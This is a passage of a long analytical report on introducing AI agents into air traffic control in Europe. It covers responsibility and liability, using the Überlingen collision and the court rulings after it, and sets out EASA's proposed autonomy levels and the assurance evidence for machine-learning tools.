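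Neither of the opponents' alternatives fully avoids the problem. Bowden and colleagues' participants missed the most failures when the software only highlighted aircraft, so keeping the controller in charge does not prevent overreliance. Software that manages all its own failures would need far stronger evidence of reliability than any practical test can directly provide. SESAR JU wants automation to handle both normal and abnormal situations, but under its roadmap the software still hands work back to a person when it nears its limits.

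Whether a person can reasonably serve as the safeguard seems to depend on the time budget. If the software warns of a problem and leaves the aircraft safely separated for several minutes, a trained controller has a good chance of taking over. If it fails without warning while two aircraft are closing head-on, the outcome depends too much on where the controller happens to be looking, even if the controller would later be blamed. The software needs its own fallback for these failures, such as Mallard's move to unoccupied levels.

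## Deciding who is responsible

A controller who was looking elsewhere when an agent failed may still get the blame, but responsibility also includes keeping the aircraft apart, possibly facing discipline or prosecution if they come too close, paying any compensation, and reporting and correcting the fault. The table shows who usually has each of these responsibilities in Europe when a controller makes an ordinary mistake.

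| Question | Usual answer today |
|---|---|
| Who must perform the task? | The controller, on behalf of the service provider |
| Who can face discipline or prosecution? | The controller, and sometimes managers |
| Who pays compensation? | The airline first, then the service provider or the state, and sometimes a manufacturer |
| Who must report and correct the fault? | The controller reports it, and the service provider investigates and corrects it |

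The only part of responsibility that software can take over is doing the task. People and organisations will still have to answer for the rest, because software cannot lose a licence, go to prison or pay damages. SESAR JU expects controllers and automation to "share responsibility for ensuring safety and efficiency", which makes sense only if "responsibility" means doing the task.

### A machine that already overrules controllers

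When two aircraft get dangerously close, the collision-avoidance system in the cockpit (ACAS, or TCAS in its most common form) gives the pilots a resolution advisory, such as "climb". Despite its name, the advisory is an order, unlike the resolutions that a tool suggests to a controller. If both aircraft carry the system, the units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A pilot who does the opposite of the advisory may therefore fly towards the other aircraft, as ICAO warned in a letter to states.

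Under paragraph 15.7.3.2 of ICAO's procedures for air traffic management (Doc 4444), once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Paragraph 15.7.3.3 suspends the controller's responsibility for separating that aircraft from any others that the manoeuvre directly affects. The British text of the matching European rule, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or after giving the crew a new clearance that they acknowledge.

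In *TCAS RA Display to Controllers*, lawyers at EUROCONTROL and DFS, the German service provider, conclude that suspending the controller's responsibility during an advisory matters legally as well as practically. A controller is liable because pilots rely on the controller's instructions, and during an advisory they rely on TCAS instead.

The lawyers also found that the rule does not clearly define which other aircraft it covers. Suppose an advisory makes one aircraft descend towards a third that has not yet received an advisory. On one reading, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping those two apart, although the third aircraft's crew still expects help. The lawyers would limit the suspension of responsibility to aircraft that have received advisories, and start it when the controller learns of them. At present it can start as soon as an aircraft departs from its clearance,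 before anyone has told the controller.

A service provider introducing an agent could copy much of this rule, which specifies whose instruction takes priority and when the controller's duty stops and resumes. But during an advisory, the pilots take over the duty of avoiding a collision. If the controller's duty were suspended while an agent separated traffic, nobody on the ground would have that duty. A rule for agents would have to assign it to someone, most plausibly the service provider.

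### The Überlingen collision

ICAO's rules were less clear on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, many of them Russian schoolchildren. Germany had left control of that airspace to the Zurich centre of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider.

German accident investigator BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) describes a centre with few safeguards left. One of the two controllers on night duty had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years. The other was working at two workstations with separate radio frequencies. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which raised the separation minimum from 5 to 7 NM and switched off the visual conflict alert. The display did not show the controller that the alert was off. The direct telephone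 lines to neighbouring centres were also out of service.

The two aircraft were at flight level 360 on tracks that crossed at right angles. The times below are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert warns a controller at Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:34:42 | The cockpit systems warn the crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend to level 350 |
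| 21:34:56 | The cockpit systems order the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's system orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's system orders a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

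The controller told the Tupolev to descend only seven seconds before the aircraft came within 7 NM of each other, which was too late to preserve separation. The Tupolev would have had to descend at more than 8,500 feet a minute to be 1,000 feet lower by then. The instruction would probably still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, but the Boeing's crew correctly followed their collision avoidance system and descended too.

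In the Tupolev, a co-pilot pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb, but the commander trusted the controller. The cockpit recording includes the words "He is guiding us down". The airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory but also gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. After seeing the Tupolev start to descend, the controller turned back to a delayed Airbus on the other frequency.

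The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also cited contradictory rules on collision avoidance and the failure of Skyguide's management to keep the open workstations staffed at night. Its stated purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign liability. Courts decided liability separately and judged some of the same actions quite differently.

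### Who answered for it

The controller on duty, Peter Nielsen, never faced trial. A Russian father whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed him in 2004. Prosecutors later charged eight other Skyguide employees, and in September 2007 a court at Bülach convicted four of them of negligent homicide. Three managers received suspended sentences of 12 months, and the leader of the maintenance project received a financial penalty of 13,500 francs, according to Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty*. The court acquitted the other four, including the controller who had been resting, according to The Independent.

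Some managers blamed the controllers for unprofessional conduct. According to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*, the judge replied that none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that someone else might have prevented the disaster. The court blamed the three managers for tolerating the practice of leaving one controller alone. In *The Überlingen Case*, Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012), two safety specialists at EUROCONTROL, see the verdict as part of a shift in blame from the people closest to an accident to those who run the organisation.

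Compensation took much longer to settle. Skyguide reached agreements with relatives of 40 of the victims, and parents received between 30,000 and 36,000 francs for a child, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland's highest court later rejected an appeal for more by other relatives. DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports that a court in Konstanz held in 2006 that the German state was liable to the Russian airline because it had never validly transferred control of its airspace to Switzerland. The government appealed and later settled, so no higher court decided the point. According to Expatica (2008), the Konstanz court also refused to make the airline share the liability, calling any error by the Russian pilot "completely insignificant", although BFU had listed that pilot's descent as an immediate cause of the collision.

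Relatives of 30 victims also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the collision-avoidance system, in Barcelona. They alleged that its software was badly designed, that it had failed to reverse its advisories when the Tupolev descended, and that its manual did not make clear that advisories took priority over controllers' instructions. The three Spanish courts that heard the case reached different conclusions.

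| Court | Defects it accepted | How it divided the fault |
|---|---|---|
| First instance, 2010 | The manual | Control centre 60%, Russian pilot 20%, makers 20% |
| Appeal, 2012 | All three | Makers 100% |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | The manual and the missing reversal | Control centre 50%, makers 50% |

Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015* (2015) explains that the makers were not liable for the design because American regulators had approved the system's specification in detail and the makers could not sell anything else. A proposed improvement to the reversal logic existed in 2000, but regulators did not approve a working version until April 2009. The makers were still liable because, in the court's view, their product had not reversed its orders when the approved design required it to. BFU, however, had found no evidence of a malfunction.

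Even after fault was divided, how much each company paid depended on which state's law applied to it. The Supreme Court first split the damages equally between the two companies. Under Arizona law, ACSS could then subtract the control centre's half from its share, but under New Jersey law Honeywell could not, because the control centre was not a defendant. For every $100 of loss, Honeywell owed $50 and ACSS $25, and the families had to seek the other $25 elsewhere.

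ICAO had received a warning before the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes how two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after a controller contradicted an advisory. ICAO did not plainly tell pilots to follow the advisory over the controller until after Überlingen. BFU also recommended that Zurich always have at least two controllers on active duty and that its equipment show when the conflict alert is unavailable. A provider introducing an agent needs to decide which instruction takes priority, how many people must be on duty and how they will know that a safety net is off.

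### Just culture and the moral crumple zone

Finding faults like these early depends on people reporting their own mistakes, and they are less likely to do so if they expect punishment. Aviation addresses this through a principle called "just culture". Under the EU's occurrence-reporting regulation (376/2014), employers may not punish staff for decisions that match their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. Controllers must report serious occurrences, such as losses of separation, within 72 hours. The provider must then report them to the authority, analyse them and correct the causes.

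The regulation protects controllers much less from prosecutors than from employers, because it leaves national criminal law in place. In 2019, Switzerland's highest court upheld the conviction of a Skyguide controller over a 2013 incident in which two airliners came too close but nobody was hurt. The Überlingen case therefore does not prove that courts now avoid convicting individual controllers.

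An agent would make it harder to tell an honest mistake from negligence. The test in just culture is whether colleagues with similar training would have done the same. If most controllers accept nearly everything a tool suggests, accepting a bad suggestion is normal conduct, and it would be unfair to punish one person for it. But if normal conduct has become careless, the provider is responsible for correcting it.

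In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) fears that the human operator of a highly automated system will take the blame anyway. She argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame and so protects the technology and the people who built it. In one of her examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had long ignored a faulty filter.

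Elish also discusses the test driver of an Uber car that was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. At Überlingen, the court convicted managers instead, although nobody knows whether it would also have convicted Nielsen, who was under investigation when he died. The two cases suggest that an operator can become a crumple zone but won't always, and that much depends on whether investigators look beyond the operator.

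Supporters of keeping a controller formally in charge reply that a named person should be accountable. If a vendor, a provider and several controllers share responsibility, each may assume that another is checking. In its review for the SafeTeam Consortium, Britain's CAA notes that operations manuals already assign decisions to nominated people, which makes clear who is accountable. It adds that putting AI into a role should not change that role's legal responsibilities.

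This is a good argument as long as the named person can control the outcome. Controllers can do so if they have time to assess a suggestion and can refuse it without penalty. They have much less control if they must watch dozens of automated clearances for a rare error, because people supervise reliable automation poorly. The named person could instead be a manager. European rules already require each service provider to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to finance and run its operations safely. That manager decides how many controllers are on duty and whether to switch the software on, the kinds of decision the Bülach court punished.

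### What the law now requires in Europe

Regulation 2017/373 requires service providers to assess the safety of any change to their systems before using it. The CAA concludes that under this regulation the provider itself would have to validate and approve a digital assistant, rather than rely only on the developer's word. Controllers need a licence valid for the sectors they work, and must stop working if they doubt they can work safely.

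The CAA also writes that liability currently falls on the controller who decides how to solve a conflict, and sees a "liability gap" because nobody has defined how developers, providers and controllers share it. This correctly describes who must perform the task, but is too broad as a description of who pays compensation. Injured passengers normally claim first from the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, the airline pays for proven injuries up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) regardless of fault, and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident. In Germany, the state is liable for controllers' negligence and can reclaim the money from them only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

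The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier to hold the developer liable. It expressly counts software as a product, which was disputed under the 1985 directive it replaces. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This presumption could matter a great deal for a learned model that even its developers struggle to explain.

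The directive reaches less far than its wide definition of a product suggests:

- It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. A tool already in use, such as LORD at Maastricht, stays under the old rules unless someone modifies it substantially.
- Only people can claim, for death, injury and some damage to property and data. An airline cannot use it to recover the cost of a damaged aircraft.
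- It covers products and not air traffic control as a service, so it does not help a passenger whose only complaint is that a controller made a mistake.
- It does not bind Britain or Switzerland.

A service provider can count as a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use or substantially changes a vendor's product. Retraining an agent on local controllers' preferences might count as a substantial change. For a tool built in-house, a court would also have to decide whether the provider used it in a commercial activity. In a 1994 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that EUROCONTROL's work was an exercise of public authority, not an economic activity. Providers could cite that ruling, but it is unclear whether the argument would succeed in a product liability case.

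The directive would also have changed the calculation of damages in Barcelona. Under the directive, a maker cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party, such as a controller, contributed to the harm. It has to pay in full and then pursue the other party for a share. Makers can still argue that the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, the defence that Honeywell and ACSS used successfully against the design claim. This defence would probably help the vendor of an agent less, because no regulator prescribes an agent's decisions the way the FAA prescribed the logic of collision avoidance.

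### The United States

The FAA runs most American air traffic control itself, so victims of a controller's negligence sue the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows this, but a judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The controller does not pay personally. In January 2025, a collision over the Potomac River in Washington killed 67 people. The government admitted liability that December, partly because a tower controller had not followed the procedure for visual separation.

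The Act would be poorly suited to claims about an agent. It covers the negligence of government employees, and an agent is not an employee. It excludes contractors, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that it does not allow liability without fault. It also exempts policy choices, and in 1984 the Court applied this exemption to the FAA's decision to check aircraft designs only by sampling. The decision to introduce an agent might also be exempt. A claimant would have a better chance if an employee had skipped a mandatory test.

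Claimants could sue the vendor under state product liability law. Since 1988, makers of military equipment have had a defence if they followed detailed government specifications, but lower courts disagree on whether the defence covers civilian equipment. If it does, and the FAA had specified the agent in detail, both the government and the vendor could be protected from a victim's claim.

### What controllers' federations want

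IFATCA's published policy is that controllers must keep overall control of the system and actively use automation rather than passively monitor it. It wants their legal responsibilities for work with automated systems to be settled. It also holds that controllers should not be liable for losses of separation caused by an automated system's resolution advisory, or for accidents caused by data they could not check.

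The demand about data is reasonable, since controllers cannot be expected to correct an error they cannot see. The demand about advisories follows the logic of the cockpit system, but pilots have to obey that system. A controller can refuse a tool's suggestion, and IFATCA wants controllers to keep that power. If they do, a blanket exemption would also cover a controller who accepted a clearance that any trained colleague would have recognised as unsafe. An exemption that gave controllers more protection when they had less real chance to intervene would fit IFATCA's two aims better.

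### One failure under three arrangements

Suppose a vendor's update gives one type of aircraft the climb rate of a faster-climbing type, so the software plans to clear B straight up through A's level. B climbs too slowly, the two come within 3 NM of each other, and the cockpit systems command an abrupt manoeuvre that breaks a passenger's arm. The table shows who would probably be held responsible in Europe if the software suggested the clearance and the controller accepted it, if the controller had 15 seconds to veto it, or if the controller was not asked.

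| | Accepted the suggestion | Did not veto in time | Was not asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to keep the aircraft apart | The controller | The controller on paper, though the software acted | The service provider, if the rules allow this at all |
| Who could face discipline or prosecution | The controller, and managers if they discouraged checking | Mainly the managers who set the time limit | The managers who approved the software or ignored warnings |
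| Who pays | The airline, then the provider or state and the vendor | The same | The same, with more likely to fall on the provider and vendor |
| Who reports and corrects | The controller and provider report, and the vendor corrects the update | The same | The provider must detect the event itself if no controller noticed |
| What is unsettled | How far a tool's advice excuses a poor decision | Whether failing to veto breaches a controller's duty | Who holds a duty written for controllers |

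The controller who accepted the suggestion has the weakest excuse, because a trained controller should have noticed that clearing B through A's level did not ensure separation. The controller would have a better excuse if the provider had praised controllers for accepting suggestions quickly or had raised traffic until they had no time to check.

With only 15 seconds to veto the clearance, the same controller would probably never have seen it unless an alert pointed it out. A provider that knew this and still relied on the veto would resemble the managers in Zurich, who knew that one person was covering the work of several. No court appears to have ruled on a missed veto in air traffic control, so a prosecutor could still argue that the controller had the last chance to prevent the failure.

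If the software did not prompt the controller, disciplining the controller would make sense only if they had ignored a clear alarm. In Europe, the passenger's claim would hardly change, because the airline has to pay regardless of which arrangement the provider chose, and a claim against the vendor depends on the defective update. In the United States, the passenger could still claim from the airline and sue the vendor, but a claim against the government would require identifying a negligent employee among those responsible for the software.

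The provider cannot show who was at fault without records of what the software proposed, what the controller could see, how long the controller had to respond and which version was running. Before the software goes into service, the provider should also agree with the vendor on who may switch it off and who pays if an update is faulty. Such a contract would close part of the gap that the CAA describes, but it cannot take away a passenger's rights or bind a prosecutor.

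## What levels of autonomy regulators would accept

A regulator has to approve the software before it enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has described what it would accept in more detail than any other regulator. It has proposed specifications for AI that advises controllers or acts under their supervision, but has published only ideas for discussion on AI that acts without supervision. None of these proposals appears to have taken effect by early December 2026.

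### The EASA levels

EASA's scale is based on both what the AI does and how closely a person oversees it. EASA (2026) describes four levels, numbered 0 to 3, in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The table adds the sublevels from the agency's latest concept paper, as summarised in the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026).

| Level | What the AI does | Who decides | What the person does |
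|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | The AI has no link to a decision | Does not deal with the AI directly |
| 1A | Improves what the person perceives | The person | Uses or ignores the information |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | The person | Accepts, changes or rejects each suggestion |
| 2A (cooperation) | Chooses and carries out actions towards the person's goal | The AI, under oversight | Watches, and can override it at any time |
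| 2B (collaboration) | Pursues a goal that it shares with the person | The AI and the person together | Works alongside it, can override it and remains mainly responsible |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | The AI | Steps in when the AI raises an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | The AI | Nothing |

In the first section's example, B has to climb through A's level. At 2A, the controller hands the climb to the software, which carries it out. At 2B, the software and the controller also share their plans with each other, so if the controller turns A for some other reason, the software adjusts B's climb.

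The previous section's 15-second veto would count as Level 2, because the software decides and the controller can overrule it. But without an alert for each clearance, the controller would see few of them in time to veto them, which in practice is closer to Level 3. EASA acknowledges that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. By that test, a provider could not claim Level 2 just by installing an override button.

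Level 3A differs from Level 2 in that the person may be somewhere else and not watching until the software alerts them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes 3A as AI that people can override and 3B as AI that they cannot, but people can already override the AI at Level 2.

### What has legal force

Most of the documents that set out EASA's position are not binding. A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that the agency publishes for comment. A concept paper comes earlier and describes the agency's thinking about rules that do not exist yet.

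| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Existing EU rules on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences | In force | Binding |
| Article 108 of the EU's AI Act | Part of a law that entered into force in August 2024 | Governs how the EU writes aviation rules, and gives service providers no direct duties |
| NPA 2025-07, 10 November 2025 (Levels 1 and 2) | Comments closed in March 2026, with replies still pending in September | None yet |
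| Second proposal, to apply the framework to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026, but apparently not yet published | None yet |
| Concept Paper Issue 02, March 2024 (Levels 1 and 2) | Published | Guidance, which EASA can apply to individual projects |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, 3 June 2026 (adds Level 3) | Comments closed on 12 August | Exploratory |

The timetable has already slipped. The NPA consultation was supposed to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, so it should have ended in February. It closed in March, and EASA had still not replied to the comments in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In early December, EASA's download page still labelled the newer concept paper "Proposed Issue 3".

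The second proposal matters more to a service provider than the first. EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controllers' licences. Until the EU amends them, no air traffic regulation will require a provider to meet the new specifications.

Guidance can still affect individual applicants before then. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for technology that the standard rules do not cover. EASA describes Issue 02 as usable but not definitive, so following it does not guarantee approval.

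The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies indirectly to air traffic control. Article 108 amends the main EU aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to these requirements.

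In May, the EU took machinery out of the Act's rules that apply directly to high-risk systems, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into machinery law instead, so machinery will follow much the same route as aviation. In September, EASA still described Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation law, but gave no date by which the aviation rules must be ready.

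In the meantime, a provider that wants to use a machine-learning tool has to satisfy the ordinary rules. It must assess the safety of the change. Since 2023, EU law has also required EASA to certify equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft. Neither requirement specifies how much evidence would be enough for a neural network.

### Why the training method matters

The first specifications cover only supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known answers, such as traffic situations paired with the instructions controllers gave. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in examples without known answers, such as groups of similar conflicts. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, hybrid systems and generative AI.

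The first specifications would therefore cover an agent trained on controllers' recorded decisions, but not one trained by reinforcement learning. Whether they would cover preference learning depends on how the developer uses the reward. Fitting a reward to controllers' comparisons is supervised learning, but training an agent to maximise that reward is reinforcement learning. Using the reward only to rank solutions generated by other software involves no reinforcement learning. The table applies this reasoning to agents and tools from earlier sections.

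| Agent or tool | How it chooses | Covered by the first specifications? |
|---|---|---|
| MAHALO's group model | Copies recorded solutions | Yes |
| Clone improved by dataset aggregation | Copies recorded solutions and experts' corrections | Probably |
| Ranking fitted to controllers' comparisons | Orders solutions that other software has generated | Probably |
| The action-stacking agents | Learned by trial and error from a reward | No |
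| Falcon | Searches for the best-scoring plan | Probably not |
| Hawk | Follows hand-written rules | Probably not AI in EASA's sense |

Falcon's regulatory position depends on how EASA classifies search methods. EASA's 2023 roadmap counted search and optimisation as statistical approaches, but Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* puts them among logic- and knowledge-based methods, a category EASA has postponed.

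*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI, which draws its own inferences, from traditional programs, in which engineers have written every rule and can trace it. A traditional program could in principle clear aircraft without supervision and not count as Level 3 AI, although it would still need approval under the ordinary rules. This distinction favours a system like ARGOS, but an applicant would still have to agree with EASA on how to classify the learned predictions used in its automatic decisions.

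A practical reason to start with supervised learning is that a reviewer can inspect a fixed set of examples and test the model on others with known answers. An agent trained by reinforcement learning produces its own examples by acting in a simulator, so the reviewer also has to trust the simulator and the reward. The application for such an agent would include the assurance case that Keane and colleagues are building for Bluebird's digital twin.

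However, a model that is easier to inspect is not necessarily safer. A clone can match held-back recordings very well and still drift into situations that nobody recorded. An applicant whose system falls outside the specifications can still ask for special conditions, but would then have to negotiate the evidence without an agreed list. An industry standard may not help, because the draft that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented is even narrower than the specifications. It covers only supervised learning, requires that the model does not adapt in use, and leaves out human factors and information security.

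### The evidence EASA asks for

EASA accepts that nobody can check every situation a learned system might meet, so in its concept papers it asks developers to limit the conditions in which the AI works and to show that it is good enough within them. Every applicant must first complete a full "trustworthiness analysis", describing the system and assessing its safety, security and ethics. How much of the remaining work applies depends on the AI's level and on how much harm a failure could cause.

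The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a conflict-resolution tool, it might specify the sector, the aircraft types, and the maximum wind speed, number of aircraft and delay in radar data. Developers also write a more detailed version for the AI, called the operational design domain. Engineers can trace each output of traditional software to a requirement, but the nearest substitute for a learned model is to show that it produced the output under conditions the developer had declared and tested.

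Testing the whole domain is difficult. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. It suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking how much data each one contains and how stable the model is there. Suppose a developer describes a conflict between two aircraft by eight quantities: their two distances from the crossing point, the crossing angle, their two ground speeds, their two climb rates and the difference in level. If the developer divides each quantity into five ranges, the number of boxes is

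5⁸ = 390,625

MAHALO's larger training set held 1,296 solutions, which would leave more than 99% of the boxes empty. A third aircraft adds at least five quantities and raises the number of boxes to at least 5¹³, or about 1.2 billion. The developer can rule out combinations that never occur and use simulation to fill other boxes, but has to justify both.

One test in each box would not be enough either. In the right-angled crossing from the first section, for example, a box for ground speeds from 440 to 460 knots would contain both safe and unsafe speeds for aircraft B.

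For data management, developers have to show where the data came from, how they selected and labelled it, and whether it represents the conditions of use. They must also keep the training and test data independent. If a developer splits one flight's radar positions at random between the two sets, the test will contain situations almost identical to those in the training data, and the model's score will be too high. Developers also need to check the labels, because a clone trained on NATS's mistaken "descend now" records would learn the wrong instruction.

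Learning assurance covers the training process and the resulting model. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and training, and the second covers building the trained model into working software. Developers have to test again in the second V because compressing a network to run on the operational computer may slightly change its outputs.

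EASA asks for two kinds of explanation. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need a detailed technical account of how the AI reached its results. The controller needs only what is useful at that moment, in time to act on it. MAHALO's results support keeping the controller's explanations short.

The human factors evidence, which covers training, alerts, override and recovery, has to show that people can do the job the design gives them. For a supervising controller, this would mean testing whether the time budget from the section on takeovers holds in the provider's own sectors, with its own controllers and its heaviest permitted traffic.

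Once the system is in service, the organisation using it must track measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can follow. EASA told Halldale that it does not currently permit a certified system to learn while in operation. Developers can train an updated model offline and introduce it as a controlled change. A tool could therefore record controllers' clicks, but could not use those clicks to rerank its suggestions overnight.

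For air traffic systems, the software assurance level (SWAL) determines how thoroughly developers must do and check their work, but it is not a measured failure rate. Levels range from SWAL 4 to SWAL 1, the strictest, depending on how serious the consequences of a failure could be and how likely the failure is to cause them.

EASA told Halldale that it would limit the criticality of AI systems at first. The draft from SAE International and EUROCAE stops at SWAL 2, so it does not cover SWAL 1, which a learned tool might need if its failure could lead directly to a collision with nothing else likely to prevent it. A developer can avoid needing SWAL 1 by putting an independent check after the learned part. By similar reasoning, EASA may not require qualification for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work if someone fully and independently verifies the output. JARVIS's assistant,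 in which CORA only ranks solutions that TESLA has checked, would probably benefit if EASA extended this reasoning to controllers' tools.

Proposed Issue 03 would also allow an EASA board to lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the developer can show that the system makes operations safer overall. The proposal excludes the most catastrophic failures and sets a minimum level. This is reasonable because a strict standard can delay a tool that would prevent accidents, but such a benefit is hard to prove in advance. Shadow operations, which the proposal would accept as a source of experience, show what the software would have done but not how many accidents it would have prevented.

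### One tool from 1A to 3A

Issue 02 works through two air traffic examples, one that predicts rates of climb and descent and one that supports time-based separation and the delivery of aircraft to the runway. Neither chooses how to resolve a conflict between aircraft en route, although Waller lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management. The climb-rate example is still a useful starting point because a conflict-resolution tool depends on such predictions.

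The table applies EASA's themes to a hypothetical tool handling B's climb from flight level 330 to 370, through A's level at 350. Each row adds to the evidence in the rows above.

| Level | What the tool does | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Shows the controller how fast B will probably climb | Data that represents the sector's aircraft types, airlines and weather, and measured prediction errors |
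| 1B | Suggests that B stop at level 340 until it has passed A | Tests showing that its suggestions ensure separation throughout the operational domain, a reason the controller can read in time, and trials with deliberately bad suggestions |
| 2A | Sends the clearance itself after the controller delegates the climb | Proof that it sends the right clearance and checks the crew's response, a clear display of which aircraft it controls, and trials showing that controllers can override it in time |
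| 2B | Also revises B's climb when the controller changes A's path | Trials in dense traffic with contradictory plans, mixed conflicts and tasks that pass back and forth |
| 3A | Handles all such climbs and calls a controller only when it nears its limits | Alerts that work outside the tested conditions, enough time for a takeover, and a fallback if nobody responds |

The most important evidence at 1A is how large the tool's prediction errors can be. A controller who knows this will stop B's climb at level 340 anyway, so an ordinary error does little harm. At 1B, the tool itself has to allow for the error, and its developers must show that it doesn't suggest a direct climb when the margin is too small.

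Bowden and colleagues' results for software that only highlighted conflicts suggest that low levels of autonomy can still be risky. An applicant therefore can't justify a lenient SWAL for a 1B tool by assuming that the controller will catch its errors. The trials with bad suggestions have to measure how often controllers catch them.

At 2A, the same wrong climb rate is more likely to lead to a loss of separation, because the clearance goes to the pilot unless the controller intervenes. The required SWAL may therefore rise. If it does, the applicant would need more evidence for the software as well as for the higher level of autonomy. Independent checks on the clearance could limit how much more software evidence is needed.

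Level 2B needs different evidence, because a tool and a controller can each perform well separately and still work badly together. In the Maastricht trial, a controller overlooked a mixed conflict, which tests of the software alone would not have revealed.

At 3A, the tool has to detect when it needs help and alert the controller early enough for them to take over. To test the timing, a developer could stop the tool at a random moment in each of 300 separate exercises and check whether every aircraft would stay separated for the next five minutes without further instruction. Five minutes is longer than the slowest takeover in the earlier head-on example. If the aircraft stayed separated in all 300 exercises, the rule of three would put the chance of a stop leaving too little time below about 1%, in traffic like that of the exercises.

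This test doesn't cover a tool that makes a dangerous mistake without detecting it. Proposed Issue 03 describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, separate software monitors the system in place of a person. Delegated oversight could catch mistakes that the tool itself misses, provided that the monitoring software doesn't share data or methods with the tool.

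EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but that article requires people to be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. A second piece of software does not obviously meet that requirement. EASA may have room to interpret it because Article 108 only requires rule-writers to take Article 14 into account. Whether software can replace human oversight is probably the largest unsettled legal question about Level 3 in air traffic control.

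### Britain, the United States and ICAO

Britain is outside the AI Act and sets its own aviation rules. *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the UK CAA's special condition for aircraft that use machine learning, finds that existing certification specifications do not adequately cover the technology. It draws on EASA's four groups of evidence. The CAA does not appear to have published an equivalent for controllers' tools, so an agent that passed Bluebird's examination would have no established route to approval, although the result would be useful evidence.

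The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It does not define levels of authority as EASA does, and it has no specifications for software that separates aircraft. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to regularly review their joint work, but *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) mentions certification, flight deck automation and data-sharing, not air traffic control.

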